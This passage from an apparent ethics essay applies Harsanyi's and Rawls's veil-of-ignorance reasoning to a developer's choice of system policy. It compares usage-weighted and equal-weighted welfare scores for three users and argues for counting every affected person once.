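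The developer's uncertainty about users also differs from Harsanyi's. She knows that she is the developer and what she stands to earn, and she may weight people by how much they use the system. Suppose Ann makes 70% of the requests, Bob 25% and Carol 5%. Weighted by use, the policy of doing the most good in total scores 0.7 × 12 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.9, and the policy of helping the worst off first scores 4.65. With equal weights, the scores were 6 and 4. The first policy's lead is much larger when weighted by use because Carol, who gets nothing from it, has only 5% of the weight. Someone who never makes a request but has to live with the results would have no weight at all.

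To use a veil over identity, the developer has to list everyone the policy affects, including people who will never use the system, and count each person once. She can still use what she knows about usage to predict how the policy will affect each person. If she isn't sure whether to follow Harsanyi or Rawls, she can report both the average and the lowest expected welfare, and say how far she would lower the average to raise the lowest. In the nurses example, moving from the first policy to the second lowers the average by 1 and raises Carol's welfare by 2. Moving from the second to the third lowers the average by another 1 but raises Carol's welfare by only 1 more, so someone could reasonably accept the first move and reject the second.
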